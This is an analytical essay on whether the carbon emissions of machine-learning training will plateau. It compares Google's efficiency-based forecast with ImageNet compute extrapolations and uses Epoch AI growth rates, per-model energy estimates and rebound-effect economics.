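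But if machine learning's share of Google's electricity use stays the same while the total grows, machine learning uses more electricity. Google used 12.2 terawatt-hours (million megawatt-hours) in 2019 and 15.4 in 2020, an increase of 26%, and it reported that its data centres used 18% more in 2022 than in 2021. If machine learning's share was the same in 2019 and 2020, its electricity use also rose by 26%. However, the published range for that share, 10% to 15%, is too wide to show whether machine learning's use rose at all. It could have grown by 89%, if the share rose from 10% to 15%, or dropped by 16%, if the share fell from 15% to 10%.

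Emissions probably rose more slowly than electricity use. According to Patterson, the average carbon-free share of electricity at Google's data centres rose from 61% in 2019 to 67% in 2020, so the rest fell from 39% to 33%. If the rest was as carbon-intensive as before and machine learning's share of Google's electricity use stayed the same, emissions from machine learning rose by about 7%, which is close to a plateau for a fast-growing technology. This estimate covers a single year, includes the effect of local contracts, and comes from a company that already followed all four practices.

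Machine learning used 10–15% of Google's electricity in 2020, and two-fifths of that went to training. This comes to between 0.6 and 0.9 terawatt-hours, enough to train GPT-3 roughly 480 to 720 times. Famous models therefore made up only a small part of Google's training, and the total depended far more on how much other training its staff did.

### Whether a plateau follows

The team predicts that total emissions from training will "at first plateau and then shrink" before the end of the decade if "all ML communities embrace these 4M best practices". The prediction covers only operational emissions from training. The article doesn't estimate the world's current training emissions, give a year for the peak or forecast how much computing developers will use. The team expects a "virtuous circle" to spread these practices. If researchers reported energy use and emissions in their papers, they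 would compete on efficiency as well as quality, and demand would shift to the cleanest data centres.

Adoption was far from universal at the time. For *Counting Carbon* (2023), Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia contacted researchers behind 500 papers from Thompson's collection and obtained training details for 95 models from 2012 to 2021. Coal, gas or oil was the main source of electricity for 73 of them, and average emissions per model grew about 100-fold over the period. These results don't refute a prediction about later years, and only 15% of the researchers replied. Some of the findings favour Patterson's team. Emissions from translation models had fallen since 2019, and ImageNet was the only benchmark on which better models systematically emitted more, though the link was loose.

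The article leaves out the amount of computing, which drives the ImageNet projection. The four practices lower the emissions from producing a given result, but developers rarely want the same result again. Training the original Transformer in an average American data centre took 316 kilowatt-hours and emitted about 136 kilograms, roughly a ninth of one passenger's share of a return flight between San Francisco and New York. Three years later, training GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computing and 4,000 times as much electricity. The 747-fold saving on the older model is real, but it is weak evidence about the emissions of a field that had moved on to much larger models.

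The results are similar for *Olmo 3*, a family of open language models from late 2025. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the main training run for the 32-billion-parameter version used 1,515 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 503 tonnes. Training GPT-3 had used somewhat less electricity and emitted slightly more, though GPT-3 had more than five times as many parameters. Chips had become much more efficient in the five years between them, and the carbon intensity at Olmo 3's Texas site was lower than the average used for GPT-3. The developers used the efficiency gains to build a better model, and emissions stayed about the same. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model had already emitted far more. Individual runs don't establish the world total, but they show that efficient chips alone don't make new models cleaner than old ones.

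Economists' work on the rebound effect helps explain why. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound: computing becomes more efficient, and demand for it is elastic, meaning it responds strongly to price. Suppose the energy and cost of each operation halve. If developers then buy one and a half times as much computing, total energy use falls by a quarter. If they buy two and a half times as much, it rises by a quarter. The savings that Patterson's team measured would be the same either way, so they don't show which case applies.

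In a footnote to the 2021 study, the team accepts that cheaper training may lead more people to train models and so raise energy use, but calls this "a better risk than to continue using inefficient models". That is a sound reason to adopt the practices, but it doesn't support a forecast that emissions will fall.

The team also points out that every project has a budget, and that a limited budget pushes developers to use computing efficiently. It suggests that this may partly explain the steady share at Google. The argument works well against the most extreme extrapolations, since no company can spend the GDP of the United States on one model. In his slides, Patterson groups that forecast with the New York City comparison under the heading "Malthusian Predictions". But budgets can grow, and the cost of the largest runs has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. Even a fixed budget would not guarantee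 lower emissions, because the same money buys more computing as computing gets cheaper.

As a precedent, the team also cites the world's data centres, which used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010 although their computing capacity grew by 550%. By 2021 only 15–20% of all computing work had moved to the cloud, so further moves could save more energy. They would help much less with the largest models, which developers such as Google and OpenAI already trained in efficient cloud data centres.

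In *Plateau That Never Comes*, Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) apply five tests to claims of this kind. They use Patterson's article as their example for the test of whether companies reinvest efficiency savings in more deployment and inference. They accept that the gains in training efficiency are large. In their view, however, a forecast that relies on voluntary good practice shows only that emissions could be lower than otherwise, and anyone who wants to expand data centres should have to prove that total burdens will fall. This argument about the burden of proof doesn't show that a plateau requires the binding limits they call for. But it does identify the gap in the case for a plateau, which is that savings per task don't guarantee savings in total. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) goes further, concluding that efforts to optimise carbon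 use have failed to curb the impacts of training and that replacing chips early to save electricity increases the impacts of manufacturing.

Patterson and colleagues write that the ultimate goal is to minimise the combined emissions of training and inference, not those of training alone. Their 2021 study gives the example of a model that uses 10% of its energy for training and 90% for inference. Doubling the training energy would be worthwhile if it cut inference energy by 20%, because total energy use would fall by 8%. With the split the team measured at Google, two-fifths for training and three-fifths for inference, the same change would raise the total by 28%. As inference takes a larger share of energy, developers who follow this advice have more reason to let training emissions grow.

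## Was the ImageNet extrapolation sound?

Patterson's team offered a rival forecast and also objected that Thompson's team had extrapolated from "faulty estimates" in the 2019 study by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum. One estimate in that study was far too high, but it barely affected the ImageNet projection. The projection has more serious weaknesses in its exponent, its choice of curve and its use of ImageNet as a yardstick.

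### An estimate 88 times too high

Strubell's team studied the carbon cost of developing language models. One of its examples was the automated search that led Google researchers to the Evolved Transformer. The search program partly trained 15,000 candidate designs and dropped more than 13,000 of them at the first check. Altogether it ran 979 million training steps. Google hadn't published any energy figures, so Strubell's team worked out what the search would have emitted on P100 graphics chips in an average American data centre:

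8 chips × 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours per step × 0.2855 lb of CO2 per chip-hour = 626,155 lb, or 284 tonnes

Patterson and colleagues, some of whom had run the search, redid this calculation in 2021. The search team had tested the candidates on a small stand-in task and enlarged only the winners, whereas Strubell's team had assumed that every candidate was a full-size model. The smaller model needed 0.00012 hours per step and processed an eighth as much text per step, so it could run on one chip instead of eight. These two differences account for a factor of 18.7.

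| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size trials, P100 chips, average data centre | 2.2 million | 284 t |
| Small trials, P100 chips, average data centre | 117,000 | 15.2 t |
| Small trials, TPU v2 chips, Google's Georgia data centre | 33,000 | 3.2 t |

The remaining factor of about five came from the hardware and the data center. Google's chips did the same work with less than a third of the energy, and the PUE in Georgia was 1.10, compared with the average of 1.58 that Strubell's team used. Clean power contributed nothing, since Georgia's electricity was slightly more carbon-intensive than the American average.

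Patterson's team called the mistake understandable because the search paper spread the necessary details over several subsections. Strubell later suggested improvements to the 2021 study.

Other writers made a second mistake by treating emissions from the search as emissions from training the model. According to Patterson and colleagues, training the Evolved Transformer once takes 120 TPU-hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kilograms of CO2. The 284 tonnes estimated for the search are about 120,000 times as much. The 2021 study compares the search to designing an efficient light bulb on a supercomputer. The designers run the simulation once, so its emissions should not be added to those of every bulb made.

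Thompson's team made this second mistake too. Both versions of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* describe the Evolved Transformer as an extreme example that took over two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars to run. In a footnote to the 2022 revision, the team defends counting searches as part of the initial cost of training. That is reasonable for a search that somebody has to run once. But the footnote doesn't address the size of the figure, which the revision repeats even though it cites the 2021 correction, published more than a year earlier.

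### Whether the mistake affected the projection

The Evolved Transformer translates text, so it isn't one of the image classifiers that Thompson's team used to fit the ImageNet curve. According to a note under the 2020 preprint's cost table, the team took its conversion rates from Strubell's study. In the 2021 article, the team is vaguer, introducing the New York City comparison by crediting "important work" at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. That may be why Patterson's team thought the search estimate was involved.

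The factor of 18.7 is therefore irrelevant to ImageNet. The factor of five could matter, because the conversions also assumed graphics chips in an average data centre. Training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes for 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the 10²⁸ FLOP in the preprint would emit about 18 million tonnes. At the location-based rate for Google's TPU v4, they would emit about 7 million. The preprint's figure was 4.5 million. The comparison is rough, since the preprint rounded to powers of ten and counted the computation the chips could have done rather than what they did, but it does not suggest that the conversions were far too high.

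Even an 88-fold overestimate in the starting figure would have had a limited effect on the curve. Dividing every model's emissions by 88 moves the line sideways on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. With the 2022 exponent of 10.8, 88 times as much computing cuts the error rate by a factor of 88^(1/10.8), or about 1.5, so the emissions projected for a 5% error rate would instead achieve 3.3%. The headline figure would have fallen from a month of New York City's emissions to about eight hours' worth, but each further halving of the error rate would still have taken about 1,800 times as much computing as the one before.

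### What the exponent measures

The slope has a much larger effect, which grows the further the trend is extrapolated. Cutting the error from 9% to 5% takes 567 times as much computing with the exponent of 10.8, but only about 23 times as much with the 5.3 measured for the NASNet family. Cutting it from 9% to 1% takes about 20 billion times as much with an exponent of 10.8 and about 110,000 times as much with 5.3.

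Soon after the preprint appeared in July 2020, critics complained that it drew on scattered results from the literature and ignored controlled experiments, in which researchers train one design at many sizes. The complaint was fair, because the preprint doesn't cite the best-known experiments of this kind at the time, by Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in January 2020.

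The 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* discusses both and explains why the team still preferred to measure the whole field. Controlled experiments cover only the designs the experimenters chose to build. Kaplan's team, for example, studied only language models trained with one optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Such experiments can't capture improvements other researchers will invent.

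The revision makes the same objection to ResNet, an image classifier from 2015, that it makes to NASNet, which is that shrinking a good model doesn't show how the field will scale up. ResNet appears to scale much better than the field as a whole because its small versions are far behind the best small models. The team compares this with a known trap in parallel computing, where a program can "scale well" to 128 processor cores and still be slower than a good program running on one.

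This is a good reason to distrust a steep curve from a weak model family. However, the field-wide line measures how much computing developers used, which isn't necessarily how much progress requires. The published models include inefficient ones and others not meant to set a record. The team's check on the most efficient tenth of models, which gave an exponent of 11.9, partly addresses this concern.

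Measurement error is harder to dismiss. The team had to estimate the computing used by many models from incomplete descriptions, and random errors in computing, the horizontal variable, flatten the fitted line. Since the exponent is one divided by the slope, a line that is too flat gives an exponent that is too high. If all the scatter came from such errors, which is an extreme assumption, the corrected slope would be the fitted slope divided by the share of variation that the line explains. For the fit behind the 2022 cost table, this is 0.093 ÷ 0.70, or 0.13, which gives a lower bound of about 7.5 for the exponent. Reaching 5% would then take about 80 times as much computing instead of 567 times. The true figure probably lies between the two, because models also differ in quality for reasons unrelated to computing.

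By the same calculation, the exponent of 9 in the 2020 preprint could have been as low as 4, the theoretical minimum. The 2022 data are much better. Even at the lower bound of 7.5, halving the error takes about 180 times as much computing, so the broad claim that improving accuracy on ImageNet came to require a great deal of computing still holds. But the exponent is far less certain than its published confidence interval of 9.5 to 12.3 suggests.

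### How fast methods improved

The cost table gives the computing needed to reach 5% error but no date for the attempt. Better methods might let a developer reach that error with much less computing in 2033 than in 2023.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known early measurement of this effect. In 2020 they retrained 15 published image classifiers and recorded how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months.

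Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out that estimates of how much computing better methods have saved depend heavily on the chosen performance level. The savings seem small at an easy level, which early models could reach with a little more computing, and enormous at a hard level, which they might never have reached. This choice alone can change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of about ten.

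Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a level by fitting one model to the whole range. They extended Thompson's 2020 collection to 124 image classifiers, and left out designs found by automated search because these probably scale differently. In their model, accuracy depends on two quantities, effective computing and effective data, and a shortage of either holds accuracy back. Effective computing is

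C = constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computing)

A year of better methods therefore helps as much as multiplying the computing by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. The paper's headline estimate is slightly slower progress, in which better methods halve the computing needed every nine months. The 95% confidence interval for that halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, so a year's progress could be equivalent to multiplying the computing by anything from 1.4 to 8.

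The central estimate is close to that of Thompson's team, whose regression with publication year implies a halving about every ten and a half months. The two groups therefore disagree little about the pace of algorithmic progress, but they used overlapping data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

They differ more on the role of data. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the error is roughly the sum of one part that shrinks with computing and another that shrinks with the number of training images. The computing part has an exponent of 1/0.154, or about 6.5, and the data part has one of about 16. More computing alone soon stops helping much, because the data part of the error remains. This may also explain the steep field-wide exponent, which was calculated with computing as the only input. The coefficients are uncertain, though, especially for the data part, which depends on statistical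 assumptions that Erdil and Besiroglu added because they had few models to work with.

They also estimated how much each factor contributed to past progress. The answer depends on which factor is changed first, so they averaged over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. Better methods accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and more computing for 35%. For ViT-H/14, a much larger and later model, the shares were about 44% each, and additional data accounted for the remaining 12%.

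The 567-fold increase in the cost table already reflects some of these savings, because its exponent of 10.8 comes from a fit that leaves out the year. Dividing the increase by the savings would therefore count some of them twice. The regression that includes the year gives an exponent of 15.5, which means that going from 9% to 5% with the methods of 2022 would take about 9,000 times as much computing. Three years of progress at the estimated pace would reduce this to about 900 times, and by around 2034 better methods would reach 5% with no increase in computing. The projected increase therefore depends on how long developers are willing to wait.

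### Whether better methods need more computing

That calculation assumes that methods improve with time, whether or not anyone builds larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, including Thompson, tested this assumption for language models. An earlier study that Thompson also co-authored had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

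The team first replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most replacements changed the requirement by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap. Even after adding published estimates for innovations it hadn't tested, the team could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

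It then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20 million for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the large models of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, the combined gain from all the improvements was a factor of 3,360. For small models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was only about 20. The switch to the Transformer and a better division of computing between parameters and training data made up 88% of the large-scale gain on a logarithmic scale.

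The measured pace of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same sparse design. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary dense Transformer it stays at a factor of two.

Vision shows signs of the same pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who applied modern techniques to a digit-reading network from 1989. With the same data and computing, he cut its error by more than half. But when he replaced it with a tiny vision Transformer, the type of model that later set ImageNet records, the result was poor, because the newer design is better only at a larger scale.

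If this holds generally, it is a problem for both camps. Patterson's team counts the savings from better models as reducing emissions, but some of these savings are available only to developers who keep increasing their computing. Thompson's team assumes a single exponent for the whole period, but a design like the Transformer changes the exponent. Another such invention could make the old trend line useless as a forecast.

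The evidence is still thin. Gundlach's team extrapolated from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and the result is sensitive to how well the LSTM scales, which few researchers have studied. The team's analysis also stops in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes the opposite, that better methods help equally at every scale. The paper acknowledges that this might be wrong and leaves the test, which would need leading models trained with very different amounts of computing, to future work.

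### The choice of curve

In the 2022 table, the power law gives 10³³ FLOP as the computation needed to reach 1% error on ImageNet. The exponential, which Thompson's team thought fitted about equally well, gives 10⁹², more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The 2020 preprint gave 10³⁷ for the power law and 10¹²⁹ for the exponential.

In the cost table's exponential, unlike in the power law, each tenfold increase in computing adds a fixed amount to one divided by the error. That quantity is 11 at an error of 9%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%, so cutting the last few percentage points of error becomes extremely expensive.

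The revision's regression table includes a third curve, also labeled exponential, in which the error itself falls by 3.3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing. The team used this curve only to check the fit and did not extend it to the targets, though doing so is simple.

| Curve | Computing for 5% error, relative to 9% | Computing for 1% error, relative to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls by 3.3 points per tenfold increase | 16 times | 270 times |
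| Power law with an exponent of 10.8 | 567 times | about 10¹⁰ times |
| One divided by the error rises by a fixed amount per tenfold increase | about 10⁶ times | about 10⁶⁸ times |

The first curve can't hold for long, because it reaches zero error at ten million times AlexNet's computing and then goes negative. It fits the existing models tolerably, explaining 62% of the variation in their error compared with 71% for the power law, though these percentages aren't strictly comparable because the first describes the error and the second its logarithm.

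Curves that look alike over the range of existing models diverge quickly beyond it. A 5% error rate is close enough to that range for the power law to be a reasonable guess, although the alternatives range from 16 times as much computing to a million times. At 1%, the answer depends almost entirely on the choice of curve, and the data can't settle which one is right. The team acknowledged that its predictions were imprecise but argued that results this extreme showed the trend was unsustainable anyway. That argument holds for the power law and the steeper exponential, but not for the third curve.

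### Wrong labels and a narrow test

All three curves rest on the assumption that a model can keep improving its score, but mistakes in ImageNet's labels limit how far it can go. Paid workers recruited online labelled the photographs. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in ImageNet's validation set, on which researchers usually report their results. A model that identified every object correctly would therefore have a measured error of about 6%. It could get below that only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes, which is possible if the training labels contain the same kinds of mistakes, but wouldn't make it better at recognising objects.

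A target of 5% is therefore doubtful as a measure of ability, and a target of 1% makes little sense. Wrong labels also distort the slope. Suppose 6 percentage points of every model's error come from bad labels. The improvement from 11.5% to 9% looks like a cut of about a fifth, but genuine mistakes would have fallen from 5.5% to 3%, or by almost half. The added computing would have reduced mistakes considerably more than the curve shows. The projection does not correct for this.

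The benchmark is also narrow, in that a small gain on its standard test set may be a poor guide to how well a model recognises objects elsewhere. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs by the original procedure, the accuracy of existing models fell by 11–14%. When Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed objects from unusual angles and in unusual settings, performance dropped by about 45%. Thompson's team uses these results to argue that models don't transfer easily to new tasks.

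### What happened by 2025

Within a year of the 2021 article, progress was already too slow to reach 5% error in 2025. Noisy Student had reached about 11.5% in November 2019, and Google's CoCa, the record holder in the 2022 revision, reached 9.0% in May 2022. If the error kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would reach 5% in about 2028.

Results published over the next few years were only slightly better, with error rates between 7% and 9%. No model appears to have reached the 5% expected for 2025, so the date was probably wrong. But the article presented it as an extrapolation of past progress, and its authors expected costs to interrupt that progress.

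A slowdown did follow, but cost doesn't convincingly explain it. By 2025 xAI had used about as much computing on one language model, Grok-3, as the 2022 table gives for 5% error. Developers could evidently afford that much computing and chose to use it on something else. Wrong labels had made further gains on ImageNet less meaningful, and language models offered more useful abilities. One language model can also do many tasks without separate training for each, so the cost of a better score on any one benchmark is a poor guide to what developers will spend.

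Thompson's exponent, a floor set by bad labels or a loss of interest could each explain the slow progress after 2022, and the slowdown alone isn't enough to tell which. A proper test would need image classifiers trained with 100 or 1,000 times as much computing as CoCa and scored against corrected labels.

The team also excluded models that generate language or audio, the models that later mattered most. It used only benchmarks with clear right and wrong answers so that it would have exact error rates. The ImageNet curve is reasonable evidence that small gains on a mature benchmark can take enormous amounts of computing. But it is a weak forecast of emissions, because the growth in computing after 2022 came from developers pursuing other goals.

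## Does efficiency outpace the growth of computing?

Developers lost interest in ImageNet but kept increasing the computing they used for training. The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates last updated in November 2026. Chips and data centres have become roughly 40–60% more efficient each year, far less than the fivefold improvement needed to keep electricity use per model level.

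### The growth formula with measured rates

The electricity needed for a training run changes each year by a factor of c × p ÷ h, where *c* is the growth of computing, *p* the change in PUE and *h* the improvement in hardware efficiency. PUE has little influence. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, puts the overhead of large AI data centres at 10–30% and assumes it will stay the same.

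EPRI uses a growth rate for computing of 4.2 times a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9. That rate covers frontier models, meaning the largest models of every kind, whereas the fivefold estimate covers only language models and starts later.

Estimates of how fast hardware efficiency is improving depend on which chips they include. Efficiency rose by 26% a year among 47 graphics chips from 2010 to 2023, and by 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The larger sample gives a more reliable average, but the smaller one is closer to what developers use for their largest models. Recent chips fit either rate. Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024, is close to the lower one. It performs 127% more operations per second than the H100 of two years earlier and draws 1,000 watts instead of 700, so it does about 60% more work per joule, an improvement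 of roughly 27% a year.

These rates compare chips that handle numbers in the same format. Developers have also switched to shorter formats, which store each number in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 and take less energy to process. Epoch AI estimates that over ten years better hardware reduced the power needed for a given amount of computing 12-fold and shorter formats reduced it another 8-fold. Together, these gains amount to a 96-fold increase in efficiency, or about 58% a year. The gains from shorter formats will run out sooner than those from hardware, because the number of bits can be halved only a few more times.

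The electricity for a frontier training run grows 2.7-fold a year if computing grows 4.2-fold and efficiency improves by 58%, or 3.6-fold if computing grows fivefold and efficiency improves by 40%.

A more familiar figure is the yearly doubling of the power used for frontier training, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.2. Power is the rate of energy use, and it has grown more slowly than the energy per run because training runs have become longer. Spreading the same computing over twice as many days halves the power but saves no energy. Run times have grown by 26% a year among notable models and by about 50% among frontier models. Multiplying the growth in power by the growth in run time gives growth in energy of 2.6 to 3.2 times a year, close to the result from the formula.

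Three well-known models illustrate the trend. The energy column is Epoch AI's estimate of peak power times the reported or estimated length of the run.

| Model | Release | Computing (FLOP) | Peak power | Length of run | Energy at peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4.8 MW | 14.8 days | 1.7 GWh |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19 MW | about 95 days | 43 GWh |
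| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 110 MW | about 120 days | 320 GWh |

The energy figures are too high because data centres don't always run at peak power. GPT-3 actually used 1.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh). But if the error is similar for all three, the growth rates are still about right. Between GPT-3 and Grok-3, computing grew about 1,100-fold and energy about 190-fold, so efficiency improved about sixfold. Per year, computing grew 4.4-fold, efficiency improved by about 45%, and energy tripled.

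Newer figures for data centres suggest that computing is still growing faster than efficiency. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power capacity 2.3-fold, which implies that efficiency again improved by about 40% a year. These records measure capacity, and a site's owner may use only part of it for training.

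This growth occurred despite savings from better methods. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance to a third each year. Combined with a 40% improvement in chips, this would cut the energy for a fixed result by more than three-quarters each year. Patterson's team was therefore right that repeating an old result takes much less energy over time, but the energy for the newest models roughly tripled every year over the same period.

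The industry as a whole has grown more slowly than its largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If those chips become 40% more efficient each year, the electricity needed to run each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. Similarly, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year. Both figures include inference, so they reflect the growth of training only if training's share of the total has stayed the same.

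Efficiency kept up with the growth of computing between 2010 and 2018, the precedent that Patterson's team cited. The world's data centres barely increased their energy use in that period, but their computing capacity grew by just 26% a year. Chips have since improved at least as fast, but the demand for computing has grown much faster. American data centres doubled their power demand between 2018 and 2023.

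### Estimates for 234 models

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (October 2025, later revised), Clément Morand, Aurélie Névéol and Anne-Laure Ligozat of Université Paris-Saclay looked beyond the largest models. They took 897 entries from Epoch AI's database of notable models and found enough information to estimate the training energy of 234.

For 131 models, the developers had disclosed the length of training and the number of chips. Multiplying the two gives the total in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. For the other 103, the team worked backwards from the amount of computing:

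GPU-hours = training FLOP ÷ (the chip's peak FLOP per hour × 0.27)

The factor of 0.27 means that chips typically achieved 27% of their peak speed. The team derived it from 100 models for which both methods were possible. The team then converted GPU-hours into energy using the chips' rated power, added the energy used by the rest of the server, and applied a PUE of 1.2 to every model from 2018 onwards. For emissions, it used the average carbon intensity of the country where the developer was based.

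Training GPT-4, for example, took an estimated 57 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. The servers used 27.4 GWh and the data centre's overhead another 5.4 GWh, a total of 32.8 GWh, or about 25 times as much as GPT-3. Emissions came to about 15,000 tonnes, including 3,300 from making the hardware. Operational emissions were about 22 times GPT-3's 552 tonnes.

The team found that energy use and emissions per model grew exponentially between 2013 and 2025. The rate is less clear because the paper doesn't state the logarithm base or time unit used in its regression. If the unit is days, energy grew by about 37% a year with natural logarithms and about 106% with base 10. The higher figure is closer to Epoch AI's data, in which power for notable models grew 1.8-fold a year and runs became 26% longer each year, so energy grew about 2.3-fold a year. Release date explains only 32% of the variation,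 because developers still publish many small models alongside the huge ones.

The growth doesn't depend much on the assumed chip speed. Replacing 27% with 20% raised average emissions by 10%, while replacing it with 35% lowered them by 17%. Individual estimates can be much further off. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, the method gives 220 tonnes, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, because it assumes the wrong location and electricity supply.

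Selection bias is a bigger problem, because the 234 models are about a quarter of a database that covers only models notable for their performance or influence, and their developers disclosed more than most. The trend also describes individual training runs, while total emissions depend on the number of runs as well. The total would grow faster than emissions from a typical run if developers trained more models, and it could fall even as those emissions doubled if developers trained far fewer.

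### Google's electricity use

A company's total electricity use avoids the selection problem because it includes every training run, published or not. Google's use rose by 26% from 2019 to 2020, and its data centres used 18% more in 2022 than in 2021. In 2024 they used 27% more than in 2023, according to Google's 2025 environmental report, as cited by Gujral and colleagues. At that rate, their use would double in about three years.

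According to the same report, Google's data centres deliver over six times as much computing power per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier. That is an improvement of about 43% a year, in line with the figures for leading chips. Google's electricity use grew by 27% in 2024. If efficiency improved by 43% that year as well, its computing grew by about 82% (1.27 × 1.43 = 1.82), and without the improvement its electricity use would also have grown by 82%.

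It is unclear how much of the increase came from training, because Google's data centres also run its search engine, YouTube, its cloud customers' software and its own AI products. Patterson's team estimated that machine learning made up 10–15% of Google's energy use in 2019–2021, but that estimate is too old to apply to 2024. Google attributes the recent growth in its electricity use to AI, so the share has probably risen.

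### When a rebound exceeds the saving

Efficiency may also have contributed to the growth in computing. Economists call this a rebound effect and measure it as the percentage of the expected saving that extra use cancels. When it is over 100%, electricity use rises. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

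The size of the rebound depends on how strongly use responds to cost, which economists express as an elasticity, *ε*. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in cost increases use by about 2%. Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor of *h* and that the cost of each operation falls by the same factor. Developers then do *h*^ε times as much computing, and each operation takes 1/*h* as much electricity:

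change in electricity use = h^ε ÷ h = h^(ε − 1)

Efficiency gains raise total electricity use when the elasticity is above 1. If efficiency doubles, electricity use falls by 29% with an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same with an elasticity of 1, and rises by 41% with an elasticity of 1.5.

This rule assumes that cost falls as fast as electricity use per operation. But energy makes up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Halving energy use would therefore cut total cost by 3% at most. Even if the elasticity were 3, developers would do only about 10% more computing, and electricity use would still fall by about 45%. An improvement that saves only electricity is very unlikely to increase total electricity use by lowering costs.

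However, Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar has also risen, by 49% a year since 2023, slightly faster than their energy efficiency. If performance per dollar improves by a factor of *d* and energy efficiency by a factor of *h*, electricity use changes by a factor of *d*^ε ÷ *h*, where ε is the elasticity. Electricity use therefore rises if ε is above ln *h* ÷ ln *d*, which is 0.84 when *h* is 1.40 and *d* is 1.49. So a new generation of chips can increase total electricity use even if the elasticity is a little below 1. Better algorithms reduce cost and electricity use by about the same proportion, so their threshold stays at about 1.

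### Whether efficiency caused the growth

The elasticity is hard to measure because prices were not the only thing that changed. If cheaper chips had caused all of the fivefold yearly growth in training computing, the elasticity would be about 4 (ln 5 ÷ ln 1.49), and rebound would far exceed the savings. But that growth combines a yearly rise of about 3.5-fold in spending on frontier training with a rise of roughly 1.5-fold in computing per dollar. Spending may have risen because cheaper computing made larger models worthwhile, which would be a rebound, or because investors expected large profits from AI and would have spent more even if chips had stopped improving.

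Morand's team found that models trained on more efficient chips used more energy, and described the pattern as "consistent with rebound effect". The pattern is also consistent with no rebound. Newer chips are more efficient and newer models are larger, so efficiency and energy use would rise together even if one didn't cause the other.

The team's evidence on software is weaker. It divided the amount of computing used to train each model by the model's number of parameters, expecting the ratio to fall as designs improved. The ratio stayed level or rose, and the team inferred that growing demand had outweighed the savings. But the ratio depends mainly on how much data developers use per parameter. A developer who trains a smaller model on more text raises the ratio, even if the model is better for the same amount of computing. Gundlach and colleagues counted a better balance between parameters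 and data among the most important advances in efficiency.

The timing of the growth suggests that falling prices were not its main cause, because computing grew more slowly when chips were getting cheaper faster. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, took over the market. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024.

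The surge in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which suggests companies bought chips because they had seen what the models could do. This doesn't rule out a slower kind of rebound, since nobody could have afforded to train GPT-4 without a decade of improvements in chips.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model matched or beat the largest Llama 3.1 model on benchmarks, using about a tenth as much computing for training. When DeepSeek's next model, R1, became popular in January 2025, commentators debated whether developers would need fewer chips. EPRI notes that every large American cloud company still announced a substantial increase in AI investment for 2025. DeepSeek may not have caused these increases, since companies plan large data centres well in advance. But the episode counts against the idea that a more efficient method by itself reduces demand.

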